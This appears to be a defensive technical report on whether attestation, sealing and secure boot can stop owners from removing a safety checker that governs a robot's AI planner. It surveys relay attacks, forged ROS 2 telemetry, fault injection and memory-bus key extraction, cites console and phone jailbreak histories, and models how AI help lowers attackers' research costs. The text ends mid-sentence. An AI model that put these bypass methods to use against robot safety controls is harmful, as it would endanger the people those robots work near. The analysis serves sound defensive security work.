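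*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that splits the verifier's task into two checks. Existence checking, which is all that ordinary attestation does, establishes that a genuine chip produced the report. Residence checking establishes that the chip is inside the device in front of you.

One proposal for the residence check is to time the reply, because forwarding takes longer. If the untouched robot is 30 kilometres away, forwarding through optical fibre adds about 0.3 milliseconds. In tests by Jin and colleagues, on different hardware, the time to produce an attestation varied by about 4 milliseconds from one to the next. Real networks add further delay, but the delay from a relay across a car park could easily be too small to distinguish from this variation.

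Sending the challenge over a cable plugged into the robot doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) points out that an accomplice can plug a similar cable into the robot's twin and repeat the challenge there. The same trick works for any challenge a machine can send, so the paper proposes involving a person's body instead. In the hospital example, a guard would put his finger on a reader wired to the robot's secure world. The twin in the garage couldn't report the guard's fingerprint, because the guard isn't there. This might be practical at a site with a few visiting robots, though an owner could try to fake the finger or rewire the reader.

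Two newer designs offer only limited help. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays by testing whether two protected programs derive the same secret key, which happens only if they run on the same machine. This ties the report to the computer that received the question, but a robot's owner could still drive the motors with a different computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has an organisation vouch that the reporting machine belongs to it. A hospital could use this to confirm that a robot is from its own fleet, but it wouldn't help an outside party who distrusts the hospital.

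A maker can still make relays expensive. If every robot has its own certificate, the verifier can identify which robot answered and raise an alarm when the same one appears at two sites at once. An owner with 50 unlocked robots would then need close to 50 untouched computers. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which a lead attester collects reports from the other parts and forwards them together. If a robot dog's report has to include all twelve of its motor drivers, the owner needs a whole second dog rather than just its main board.

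The relying party can also avoid the problem by sending something that only the attested machine can use. For example, the report can include a public key whose private half never leaves the secure world, and the maker's server can encrypt the robot's language model with that key. If the owner relays the challenge to the untouched robot in the garage, that robot can decrypt the model but the unlocked one can't. This method protects secrets, but it can't secure a door, because an open door admits whichever robot is in front of it.

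### Reports about what the robot did

A genuine report from the right computer still covers only software. If the owner has connected their own controller to the motors, the robot may make a movement that the checker forbade. A site could therefore also ask for telemetry, meaning the joint positions, speeds and camera images that the robot recorded as it worked.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) showed how easily software can falsify telemetry. The researchers used a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot, running ROS 2 with its security extensions on. Those extensions authenticate and encrypt each message as it leaves the program that produced it. The researchers' code changed the messages just before that point, so the extensions signed the false data and delivered it as genuine.

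The attack replaced the arm's commands and telemetry at the same time. A person at a keyboard drove the real arm while a simulator carried out the original task and supplied matching sensor readings. The researchers ran a pick-and-place task 100 times with the security extensions and 100 times without them. In all 200 runs, the arm did something else while the monitoring screen showed the assigned task.

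They then tested four detectors, with 100 attacks on each:

- **Range:** Are the position, speed and effort within normal limits? 98% of attacks passed.
- **Consistency:** Does the speed match the change in position? 100% passed.
- **Correlation:** Do the joints shake together as they would in a real arm? 95% passed.
- **Timing patterns:** Do the readings vary over time like those of real hardware? 87% passed.

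Raw simulator data did much worse, passing the range check 97% of the time but the other three only 5–13% of the time, because a simulated arm at rest is too still. The researchers added a small, realistic vibration to the simulated motion and calculated positions, speeds and torques from the result, so that these agreed with one another. A verifier that relies on statistical checks must therefore keep improving them as simulators improve. The attack faked only a single photograph of the finished job, not live video, so continuous footage from several cameras would be harder to forge, at least for now.

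This attacker had ordinary software access, without administrator rights or physical contact with the robot, and an owner has much more access than that. The attack left the official ROS 2 files unchanged, so a verifier that compared only their hashes would have found nothing wrong. To detect the attack, the measurements would have to include the settings and extra libraries that each program loads.

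Shen and colleagues recommend that a secure chip at the sensor sign and number each reading. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) built a suitable system, PEARTS, described in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*. It proves to a verifier that a chosen function ran on a microcontroller after the verifier's challenge and produced the reading. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the microcontroller's operating system, and the sensor can carry on with its other tasks in the meantime. The proof only covers what happens from the point where the chip converts a physical measurement into a number, so it can't show that the camera was pointed at a photograph.

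Footage from the site's own cameras is better evidence of what a robot did, because the robot's owner doesn't control those cameras. It is available only at sites that have cameras, so it can't show what the robot did in the owner's garage.

### What the relying party can withhold

Attestation alone doesn't stop a robot that fails the check from moving exactly as before. The owner loses only what the relying party was going to provide.

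A maker can withhold updates, repairs and spare parts, and a site can keep the robot out. A company that hosts the planner can stop responding to the robot's requests, which matters most if the robot has no planner of its own. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside a device and releases the key only after attestation.

How much this matters depends on the owner. A cleaning company whose robots work in other people's buildings would lose its business if the building owners refused them entry. A hobbyist at home might miss the updates but could replace a hosted planner with an open-weight model. Someone who wants to use one robot for a single afternoon doesn't need building access, updates or a hosted planner.

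Phones have used attestation for years. On Android, Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's operator check whether a phone is running approved software, and many banking apps refuse to work on phones that fail. Many owners keep their phone's bootloader locked for this reason alone. Others have found ways to make an unlocked phone pass, sometimes with attestation keys extracted from another device. Google revokes such keys when it finds them.

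### Cheating at Battlefield

Online games are a close parallel. The player owns the PC, can change anything on it and may want to run a cheat program that aims for him. The game company has no physical access to the PC, but it controls the servers, and the game is worth little without them.

EA required *Battlefield 6* players to turn on secure boot. EA_Leeuw, a community manager, reports that the share of players using it rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the public test, and that a month after the October 2025 launch only 1.5% of PC players couldn't turn it on. People will evidently change their computer's security settings for something they want. EA estimates that cheaters affected about 2% of matches in the week after launch. EA_Leeuw warns that secure boot "isn't a silver bullet" and calls it a barrier that makes other detection methods work better.

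The estimate had more than doubled by the following spring. It includes suspected cheaters as well as confirmed ones, and moved like this in 2026:

| Date | Matches affected | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 5.61% | The day before EA switched on new detection features |
| 19 May | 3.14% | One week after |
| End of May | 5.09% | Cheat makers had begun to fake TPM compliance |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA was still tolerating some failures of the TPM check |
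| Start of August | 4.64% | EA had changed its way of calculating the figure |
| 25 August | 2.89% | Three days before strict TPM enforcement |
| 31 August | 3.24% | Three days after it began |

According to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), the company had tolerated some failures of the TPM check because certain motherboards had faulty TPM support. Cheat makers exploited this exception by programming their software to imitate a TPM. The exception covered 1.24% of active accounts, and EA found that most of them were using it to cheat. EA took just over three months to close the exception because it first had to get manufacturers to fix the boards and had to give honest players time to update.

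A robot maker would face the same choice about whether to let robots that fail attestation keep running. Some will fail without any tampering, after a botched update or a repair with the wrong part, and a hospital won't want them stuck in a corridor. But if the maker lets these robots through, owners will learn to imitate the fault on robots they have tampered with.

The figures are weaker evidence about how well the check works. The rise after 19 May suggests that faking the TPM was worth the effort, but EA later found that reports against highly skilled players had inflated the estimate, and changed the calculation as a result. Most of the August fall, reported in *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026), came before EA began blocking anyone for a failed TPM check. In September, the first full month of enforcement, EA's software blocked 439,945 attempts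 to cheat or tamper with the game, compared with 226,592 in June (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*). The increase could mean better detection or more cheating, and EA prefers to measure the share of matches affected.

*Call of Duty* uses attestation in the full sense. Microsoft's servers check the PC's TPM and secure boot settings, because a check on the player's own machine is easier to fool (Call of Duty, *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2025). Since mid-2026, the game has put players who fail into separate matching pools (Call of Duty, *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2026). The advantage of this penalty is that a wrongly suspected player can still play. The equivalent for robots would be restricted access, such as allowing a hospital robot that fails into the loading bay but not the wards. Techopedia reports online claims that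 people could bypass the game's protections. The publisher, Activision, replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

Both companies also face cheating devices that plug in between the controller and the PC and steady the player's aim. The PC passes every check because nothing on it has changed. Attestation of a robot's computer would likewise miss a second computer connected to the robot's motor wires. Call of Duty's publisher detects the devices by other means and temporarily bans the players who use them. It reports that nearly two-thirds of the banned players don't use the devices when they return.

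Experience with games suggests that attestation can get most ordinary users to comply and force cheat makers to keep finding workarounds, but it needs constant maintenance and a company willing to turn customers away. Game companies also have an advantage over robot makers, because cheaters have to reconnect to the company's servers for every match.

### When the robot works offline

A farm robot may be offline for weeks, and the owner of any robot can disconnect it from the network. While a robot is offline, an outside party can't request an attestation report or withhold anything the robot needs.

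The TPM can still enforce something locally by sealing a secret, which means releasing it only if the TPM's registers contain particular values. A maker could seal the key that the checker uses to authenticate motor commands. If the owner changes any measured program, the registers hold different values at the next start-up, the TPM withholds the key, and the motor drivers ignore the robot's commands. The maker has to reseal the key with every legitimate update, or the update will immobilise the robot.

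Sealing doesn't account for flaws discovered after the software was approved. To address this, the maker could issue a pass that expires. Birkholz and colleagues mention a related device, a hardware watchdog that restarts a computer unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. On a robot, the motor drivers could be designed to run only with a current pass from the maker, which would make them relying parties. They have little computing power, but *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) presents a protocol for such devices that needs neither public-key cryptography on the device nor a direct connection to the verifier.

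The maker then has to choose how long a pass lasts. A seven-day pass lets an owner who refuses an update use the old flaw for up to a week longer. A one-day pass shortens that window, but a two-day failure of the maker's servers would then stop every honest customer's robot, and if the maker went bankrupt, all of them would stop for good. Farmers and hospitals would have good reason to reject such a robot.

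Expiry also requires a clock that the owner can't set back. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the main operating system. A driver could count its hours of operation instead, but this works only as long as the owner doesn't tamper with the counter.

Offline, then, the only relying parties left are chips inside the robot, and the owner can reach all of them with a screwdriver.

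## What physical access does to these protections

An owner who has opened the case can also attack the main processor, which contains the boot ROM, the fuses and the secure world. One method is fault injection, which disturbs the chip's power, clock or circuits so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. Another is to read the signals on the wires between the processor and its memory chips. The owner can extract the secret keys inside the chip by either method or by examining the silicon in a laboratory.

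Chip makers mostly don't promise to stop any of this. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 50 papers, explains that TrustZone is meant to defend against software in the normal world, not against hardware threats. A security standard for trusted execution environments from GlobalPlatform, an industry body, covers an attacker who owns the device, but only one who downloads an exploit from the internet and has no special equipment.

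### Making the chip skip a check

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Even a moment outside these limits can make it lose a value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction that halts start-up after a failed signature check, it runs the owner's program. The owner doesn't need to forge a signature or find a bug, so even formally verified code can fail this way.

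The cheapest form of fault injection is voltage glitching, which very briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage. Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil can have the same effect without changes to the circuit board. Lasers are more precise but need more elaborate equipment.

Most attempts fail, but the attacker can automate them and needs only one success. *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on a recent phone processor, MediaTek's Dimensity 7300. Engineers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, took about three months to gain complete control of the chip through its boot ROM using electromagnetic pulses. Once they had developed the attack, 0.1–1% of attempts succeeded and they could make about one per second, so the average wait was between 2 and 17 minutes.

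Ledger's result shows that the complexity of modern chips isn't enough protection by itself, although Shepherd and colleagues had noted that fast clocks and multiple cores make these chips harder to disturb precisely. A well-defended older chip can resist attack for much longer. The Xbox One lasted 12 years before a researcher broke its boot ROM by fault injection, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

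### The Tegra X2 and Tesla's Autopilot

NVIDIA introduced the Tegra X2 in 2016 and sold it to robot makers in the Jetson TX2 module, a predecessor of Thor. Tesla used the chip in its Autopilot computer, and Mercedes-Benz used it in dashboard systems. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chip contains a hidden bootloader for NVIDIA's own testing that runs programs without checking their signatures. NVIDIA disables this bootloader by burning fuses before it ships the chips. A voltage glitch made the processor briefly behave as if the fuses weren't burned, so it started the bootloader.

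The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges, before any signature check. They copied the boot ROM and extracted keys for decrypting later boot software. Their equipment was cheap and easy to buy, and once they had worked out the attack, repeating it took seconds.

A glitch affects only one start-up. But Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could install a small circuit that repeats the glitch at every start-up, as sellers of modified Nintendo Switch consoles had already done. A robot with this kind of circuit could run the owner's software permanently.

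The 2021 experiments used a developer kit, not a car. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes a talk by the researcher Amber Katze, who took the work further four years later. She began with the Magic Leap One, a headset whose maker had shut down the servers needed to activate it. She used fault injection to copy the boot ROM from a developer kit, studied the code, and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot hardware, and NVIDIA can't patch it.

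Katze needed fault injection for her research, but an owner needs only her exploit and a USB connection. The same happened with the previous chip, the Tegra X1, when researchers used glitches to read the boot ROM and then found a software bug in it. A robot maker therefore can't dismiss fault injection just because few customers own the equipment.

Tesla later replaced the X2 with a chip of its own design, and researchers from the Technical University of Berlin broke that chip by voltage glitching in 2023. They made it load a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login. Notebookcheck's *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students* puts the cost of their tools at 600 euros. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), the work took several months, but the chip had no protection against fault injection and any professional hardware laboratory could do the same. Keysight sells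 security testing and so has an interest in making this claim, but the low cost of the tools supports it.

### What is known about later Jetson chips

After the 2021 study, NVIDIA repeated the experiments, confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. Some independent evidence supports this. Bittner and colleagues found most of the recommended software defences in leaked boot ROM code for a revised Tegra X1, and NVIDIA had patented a circuit in which separate parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the X2 is out of production and that later chips don't have the most serious flaws Katze found.

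Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that NVIDIA now writes boot ROMs in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that certain errors are absent. This should make bugs like the one in the USB recovery mode less likely, but it doesn't stop glitches. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a summary of a 2025 talk by NVIDIA engineers, also mentions hardware protections against glitches but doesn't say how well they work.

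None of this evidence measures how often a glitch succeeds on Orin or Thor. Neither the X2 result nor a statement that Thor has countermeasures shows whether Thor is vulnerable. A robot maker who plans to rely on the chip should ask NVIDIA for test results or pay a laboratory to attack a production module.

### Listening to the memory

Most of a protected program's data goes to memory chips outside the processor. Many processors encrypt this data before sending it, but an attacker can still insert a device called an interposer between the processor and memory and record the encrypted traffic.

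*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on servers, disclosed in October 2025. The attack used an interposer built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. It worked on recent Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

The weakness was that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always looks the same in encrypted form. A listener can recognise repetitions without being able to decrypt the data. When a program uses a secret key in a calculation, the pattern of repetitions can reveal the key.

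The researchers used this to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. With these keys they could sign a report claiming that any software was running on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says this takes about 15 minutes and that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at the highest trust level. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors by presenting another computer's report as their own.

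A robot's owner who could forge reports like this wouldn't even need the untouched robot that a relay attack requires.

### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so updating them wouldn't be enough. MediaTek similarly told Ledger that it designs the Dimensity 7300 for consumer products and doesn't harden it against electromagnetic attacks.

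The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves, another name for trusted execution environments, are supposed to protect against physical access. Customers use them because they don't want to trust whoever runs the computer. The chip makers' position makes more sense for a large data centre, where guards and cameras keep strangers away from the machines and the operator has a reputation to lose. The Ritual essay argues that an attestation report should therefore come with a signed statement of who has custody of the hardware.

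Some of the affected services have begun checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Neither remedy works for a privately owned robot, because proof of who holds the processor would correctly identify the owner, whose tampering the safety checker has to withstand.

### What carries over from servers to robots

TEE.fail broke Intel's and AMD's protected environments for servers, which Jetson modules don't use. The attack also depended on features of those servers. The researchers could put the interposer between a memory board and its slot, but Jetson modules have their memory built in, so an attacker would have to work on soldered parts. On the Intel servers, the researchers could also use an operating system they controlled to decide where protected data went in memory, whereas under TrustZone the secure world manages its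 own memory.

According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, Jetson Orin and Thor encrypt their main memory by default to protect against hardware snooping. They use AES-XTS, the same deterministic method that Chuang and colleagues exploited. This shared method gives researchers a reason to examine Jetson, but it isn't evidence that the attack works there. If a robot's processor doesn't encrypt its memory, someone snooping on the memory traffic wouldn't need to exploit repeated ciphertext.

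Listening could expose the keys used by the firmware TPM and the motor authorisation program, which both run in the secure world. An owner who learned those keys could command the motors from another computer and send forged reports to the maker while the plan checker kept running correctly. Listening wouldn't by itself change the checker, and the checker's safety rules don't need to be secret.

### What an extracted key is worth

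The most valuable key, the maker's private signing key, isn't in the robot, so no physical attack on a robot lets its owner sign new software for the fleet.

The keys from the Tegra X2 were for decryption. NVIDIA supplied the same kind of encrypted bootloader for every Tegra X2, so keys from one chip let researchers read code that other devices also run and look for bugs in it. A key shared in this way across a whole robot model justifies a lot of laboratory time, because one extraction affects every robot of that model.

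A key unique to one robot is much less useful to an attacker. The Berlin researchers extracted the key that a Tesla Autopilot computer used to identify itself to the company's servers (Chaos Computer Club, 2023). Someone with that key could presumably impersonate only that car, and only until Tesla stopped accepting the key. Unique keys limit the damage only if somebody checks for misuse. If a maker's server accepted any report with a valid certificate, an owner could extract one key and use it for a thousand robots.

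Makers can also undo this protection by not setting a key. According to Kaiser, the settings exploited in the Jetson start-up attack are encrypted with a key that comes from a fuse, and if the maker leaves that fuse at its default, an attacker can replace the encrypted settings with their own.

### How much the countermeasures help

Boot code can check a signature twice, so that skipping one instruction isn't enough. If each check failed as often as the one in Ledger's experiment, and the failures were independent, both would fail together between once in 10,000 attempts and once in a million. At one attempt per second, the average wait would rise from minutes to between three hours and 12 days. An owner who has the robot at home can wait that long. The failures may also not be independent. MITRE's *TID-105*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, lists research on defeating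 glitch protections with several glitches in a row.

Programmers can also represent "accepted" and "refused" as long patterns that differ in many bits, instead of as 1 and 0, which differ in only one. A fault is then unlikely to turn one value into the other. Bittner and colleagues recommend such measures but caution that nobody has a model of every fault that can occur, so software can only reduce the chance that a fault defeats the check.

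Another approach is for the chip to detect the glitch and shut down. Raspberry Pi built detectors into the RP2350, a small, inexpensive chip that could control a motor, along with a second circuit that repeats important checks. It then invited people to break the chip. Four winners received $20,000 each for attacks that between them used voltage, lasers and electromagnetic fields, according to heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350*. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that even at their most sensitive, the detectors missed a significant share of voltage glitches. Raspberry Pi has since fixed some of the flaws in a new revision of the chip, but older chips still have them.

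Raspberry Pi's next challenge asked for attacks that recover a key by measuring the chip's power consumption while it decrypts software. After almost six months nobody had won, and the company made the challenge easier by removing one of the defences (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). This suggests that careful design can make one specific attack difficult, though it doesn't prove that the decryption is secure.

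Keys can go in a separate secure chip, like the one in a bank card. Evaluators test these chips against attackers with laboratory equipment, and Shepherd and colleagues note that they usually reach a higher level of certification than trusted execution environments. Ledger, which sells products containing secure chips, recommends them, but its own laboratory has broken some. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes attacks on three successive versions of one Microchip product, reported in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Microchip changed the program for each version but kept the same silicon, including the memory that the laser could disturb.

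If a secure chip only stores the motor key, the owner can also glitch the main processor into requesting authorisation for a forbidden movement, without extracting the key. It would be better for the secure chip to run the small formal check itself before using the key. The 500 bytes of true-or-false values in the earlier example might well fit on the chip, but it would still depend on the main processor for the map.

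Finally, the maker can make the electronics hard to reach. NVIDIA suggested to the Tegra researchers that makers cover sensitive parts with tough epoxy and fixed metal shields. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker who needs to break only one device could move the chip to another circuit board. A tamper-detecting enclosure offers more protection. It typically surrounds the circuits with a fine conductive mesh and erases the keys if anyone cuts it. Banks use such enclosures for their key-storage machines, which stay in racks. A robot falls over, gets wet and needs repairs, and a false alarm would immobilise it. The mesh also needs battery power even when the robot is off. The enclosure would have to cover every motor driver that holds a key, which means twelve on a robot dog.

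### The cost per robot

These defences affect two different costs. If R is the one-time cost of research, n is the number of robots that people unlock with the result, and c is the cost of unlocking each one, the average cost per robot is

R/n + c

Three hypothetical attacks each take $100,000 of research but differ in their cost per robot. A glitching implant costs $400 for parts and a technician's time. A software exploit shared online costs $10 for a cable and a few minutes' work. In the third attack, a laboratory extracts a unique key from each robot's chip, which costs $12,000 for three eight-hour days at $500 an hour. This estimate is based on an attack on the RP2350 that took several days per chip and used a machine that rents with its operator for $400–600 an hour. The other figures are illustrative.

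| Robots unlocked | Implant | Shared software exploit | Key extraction in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,400 | $100,010 | $112,000 |
| 100 | $1,400 | $1,010 | $13,000 |
| 10,000 | $410 | $20 | $12,010 |

The three attacks cost nearly the same for a single robot, but for 10,000 robots the laboratory attack costs about 600 times as much per robot as the shared exploit. Research costs matter less as n grows, so a maker who wants to protect a popular robot should concentrate on raising c by using unique keys and tamper-detecting enclosures. Keeping the boot code secret helps less because it mostly raises R.

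A business can use the formula to decide whether an attack is worthwhile. If removing the checker is worth V per robot, the research pays for itself when

n > R / (V − c)

With V at $2,000, a company needs at least 63 robots to justify developing the implant and 51 to justify the software exploit. The laboratory attack loses money at any fleet size because it costs more per robot than the company gains.

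Not every owner pays the average, though. Once somebody publishes an exploit, R has already been spent and the next owner pays only c. Katze spent months on the Tegra X2 for reasons unrelated to profit. Raspberry Pi attracted four successful attacks by offering $20,000, so $100,000 may be too high for some chips.

Patches limit how many robots a software exploit works on, but owners who want to remove the safety checker can refuse to install them. Patches therefore mainly protect against attackers who gain access to someone else's robot. A flaw in the boot ROM can't be patched, so even the robots of owners who accept updates stay vulnerable.

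### How AI changes the cost of research

Much of R goes to reverse engineering, which here means reading code to work out what it does. After the Berlin researchers got into Tesla's computer, they still had to work through proprietary formats, and Katze had to understand a boot ROM before she could find the flaw in it. AI models have become good at this work. Claude's proofs about compiled machine code required the same kind of detailed analysis. An owner can use a model to analyze a copied boot ROM or a maker's latest patch, which shows where the old version was weak.

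AI helps less with bench work. Someone still has to open the robot, solder the connections and run the attempts, although a model can help plan the experiment and interpret the results. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of reading code to a tenth. If the research for the software exploit is all code reading, R falls from $100,000 to $10,000, and the business needs 6 robots to justify it instead of 51. If $40,000 of the implant's research is bench work, its R falls to $46,000 and the threshold drops from 63 robots to 29, while the laboratory attack remains unprofitable at any number of robots.

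The drop in cost matters most when an attacker wants to unlock only a few robots. Spread over 10,000 robots, the software exploit was already cheap, and the saving is only $9 per robot. But one determined owner may be willing to spend $10,000 to unlock a rare industrial robot that nobody would have spent $100,000 on. Makers of such robots have often been safe because few people were interested in attacking them.

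Published flaws reduce R too. Kaiser says two earlier vulnerabilities in the same start-up software inspired the one he found, and an AI model can go through every public advisory for a chip family looking for similar mistakes.

Makers can use AI to find flaws before owners do, which may well give makers the advantage in software they can update. The boot ROM can't be changed after the chip is made, so its designers have to find the flaws before production. If a robot stays in service for ten years, its boot ROM has to withstand tools that are ten years newer than the ones its designers used to check it.

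## How long the locks on consoles and phones held

Plan checkers are still mostly research prototypes, so nobody has spent years trying to remove a locked one, but owners have spent decades removing the locks on game consoles. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), makers sell consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games. Copied games therefore threaten the business, and the maker has to treat its customers as attackers. Phone makers have less to lose from copied software, but they use similar chips and signatures.

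Prado's *Breaking the console* traces the first serious lock to Nintendo's NES of 1985. The console and every licensed cartridge each contained a small chip, and if their outputs didn't match, the console's chip reset the machine every second. Once owners disabled that chip, nothing triggered the reset, so the console ran any cartridge. *Safe-ROS* has the same weakness, because its robot keeps moving unless the safety program stops it.

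Sony's first PlayStation (1994) looked for a signal on the disc that ordinary CD burners couldn't copy, but its main processor never checked the game itself. Owners soldered in a small chip, called a modchip, that imitated the signal. A motor driver that accepted an unauthenticated "approved" message from a plan checker would be just as easy to fool.

### Ten breaks on six devices

Later consoles checked signatures on the software itself. The table lists an early public case of unsigned code, software the maker hadn't approved, running on each of six devices. Later breaks that reached deeper into the system have their own rows. The Switch entry leaves out some earlier exploits that gave owners less control.

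| Device | Launch | Public break | Layer of the flaw | Could an update close it? | What an owner needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 | Hypervisor | Yes | A console with one of two software versions |
| Xbox 360 | | August 2011 | Start-up check, by fault injection | No | Soldering and a cheap added chip |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | Hypervisor | Sony removed the feature it relied on | Hardware changes and a permitted copy of Linux |
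| PlayStation 3 | | December 2010 | Signing key | Not easily | Software signed with Sony's key |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Boot ROM | No | A USB cable and a piece of wire |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Mid-2024 | Kernel of the virtual machine for apps | Yes | An app from Microsoft's store |
| Xbox One | | March 2026 | Boot ROM, by fault injection | No | Soldering and an original 2013 model |
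| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 2022 | Blu-ray player software | Yes | A prepared disc and old system software |
| iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | System software | Yes | A computer and a cable |
| iPhone | | September 2019 | Boot ROM | No | A computer, a cable and a model from 2011–2017 |

Makers could respond to five of the ten breaks with an update. Of the other five, four were in the boot ROM or the hardware that runs the start-up code, and one came from a mistake that gave away Sony's signing key. The time from launch to the first break that an update couldn't properly repair ranged from 13 months for the Switch to more than 12 years for the Xbox One.

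### A patched flaw that came back

Microsoft introduced the Xbox 360's first known hypervisor flaw in an update almost a year after launch. The hypervisor is a small program that controls everything else on the console, including the operating system. The finder's report, *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007), gives a timeline. The faulty update came out on October 31, 2006, and unsigned code was running 16 days later. The finder first tried to contact Microsoft on December 15 and demonstrated the flaw publicly on December 30. Microsoft released a fix on January 9, 2007.

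The fix worked on updated consoles until 2009, when hackers found a way to put the old kernel back. Prado blames three design mistakes that a robot maker could also make: a debug interface stayed open for a moment during start-up, the console trusted a helper chip whose program nobody verified, and its rollback protection was weak. Microsoft blocked this method with another update.

In August 2011, a hacker called GliGli published an attack that worked on every Xbox 360 then on sale. A pulse on the processor's reset line made the console skip a hash comparison during start-up. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) reports that each attempt had about a 25% chance of working, so an owner might wait a few minutes for the console to start. Microsoft could not fix the weakness with an update, only in new hardware, which did not protect the tens of millions of consoles it had already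 sold.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

From the start, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. The hypervisor kept Linux away from the parts of the machine that protected games. For more than three years, nobody publicly broke the console's security.

George Hotz, who had already unlocked the iPhone, announced the first break of the PlayStation 3 in January 2010. He took five weeks and used a combination of hardware and software changes, according to The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010). He got in through OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux. Sony had already left the feature out of its new slim model, and it then issued an update that removed OtherOS from older consoles too.

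In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow presented *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010), which described a far worse flaw. Sony's signature method requires a new random number for every signature, but Sony had used the same number every time. Each signature in effect gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number, which isn't enough to solve for either. Because Sony reused the number, two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone could work out the private key.

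Hotz published the key a few days later. Owners could then sign their own software so that the console accepted it as Sony's. Sony couldn't easily revoke the key, because consoles already sold depended on it at the root of their start-up chain. A hardware security module wouldn't have protected the key, because the signatures revealed it.

A member of fail0verflow told the BBC that the group attacked the console because it had lost Linux (TMCnet, 2011). A reader who attended the talk wrote on Slashdot (2010) that the speakers had answered the objection that four years was a long time for a console to last. They counted from when Sony dropped Linux, which made it about 12 months.

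*Playstation 3 Hacking*, an essay from before the break, had already linked the console's survival to Linux. In its list of hacked devices, the iPhone and Nintendo's Wii lasted one month each, the PSP handheld two months, and the Xbox 360 twelve, while the PlayStation 3 was still unbroken. Hackers usually wanted to run Linux or home-made programs, and piracy was a side effect. The essay also finds that better-protected devices lasted longer, so the PlayStation 3's long run could be explained by its protection as well as by Linux.

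The signature mistake was so basic that the console wasn't well protected, which suggests that attackers' lack of motive mattered more than the strength of the lock. This evidence isn't decisive, because the earlier breaks may have helped fail0verflow examine Sony's software. Allowing Linux also carried a risk, since it gave Hotz a place on the machine from which to attack the hypervisor.

A robot maker might likewise leave Linux open to customers and lock only the secure world. The PlayStation 3's history supports this design, as long as the maker assumes that attacks will start from Linux. It is also a reason not to remove customers' access to Linux after selling the robot.

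### What Microsoft assumed about Xbox One owners

Tony Chen, an engineer who had worked on Xbox security since 2011, explained the Xbox One's design in talks in 2019. He wrote that hackers had modified every earlier console to run copied games, but that no one had cracked the Xbox One or PlayStation 4 for piracy or cheating in almost six years (Chen, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, 2019). He overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* dates that console's unlocking to 2016.

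Chen's team assumed that the attacker was the console's owner, who could use any tool he could afford and had access to every pin on every chip. They trusted only the silicon inside the main processor, whose features were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. They treated everything the processor read from the disc drive, hard drive, flash storage and main memory as possibly false. According to 3mdeb, the goal was to make modifying a console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Microsoft accepted that a laboratory with semiconductor equipment could do more than an owner could.

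The design had several layers:

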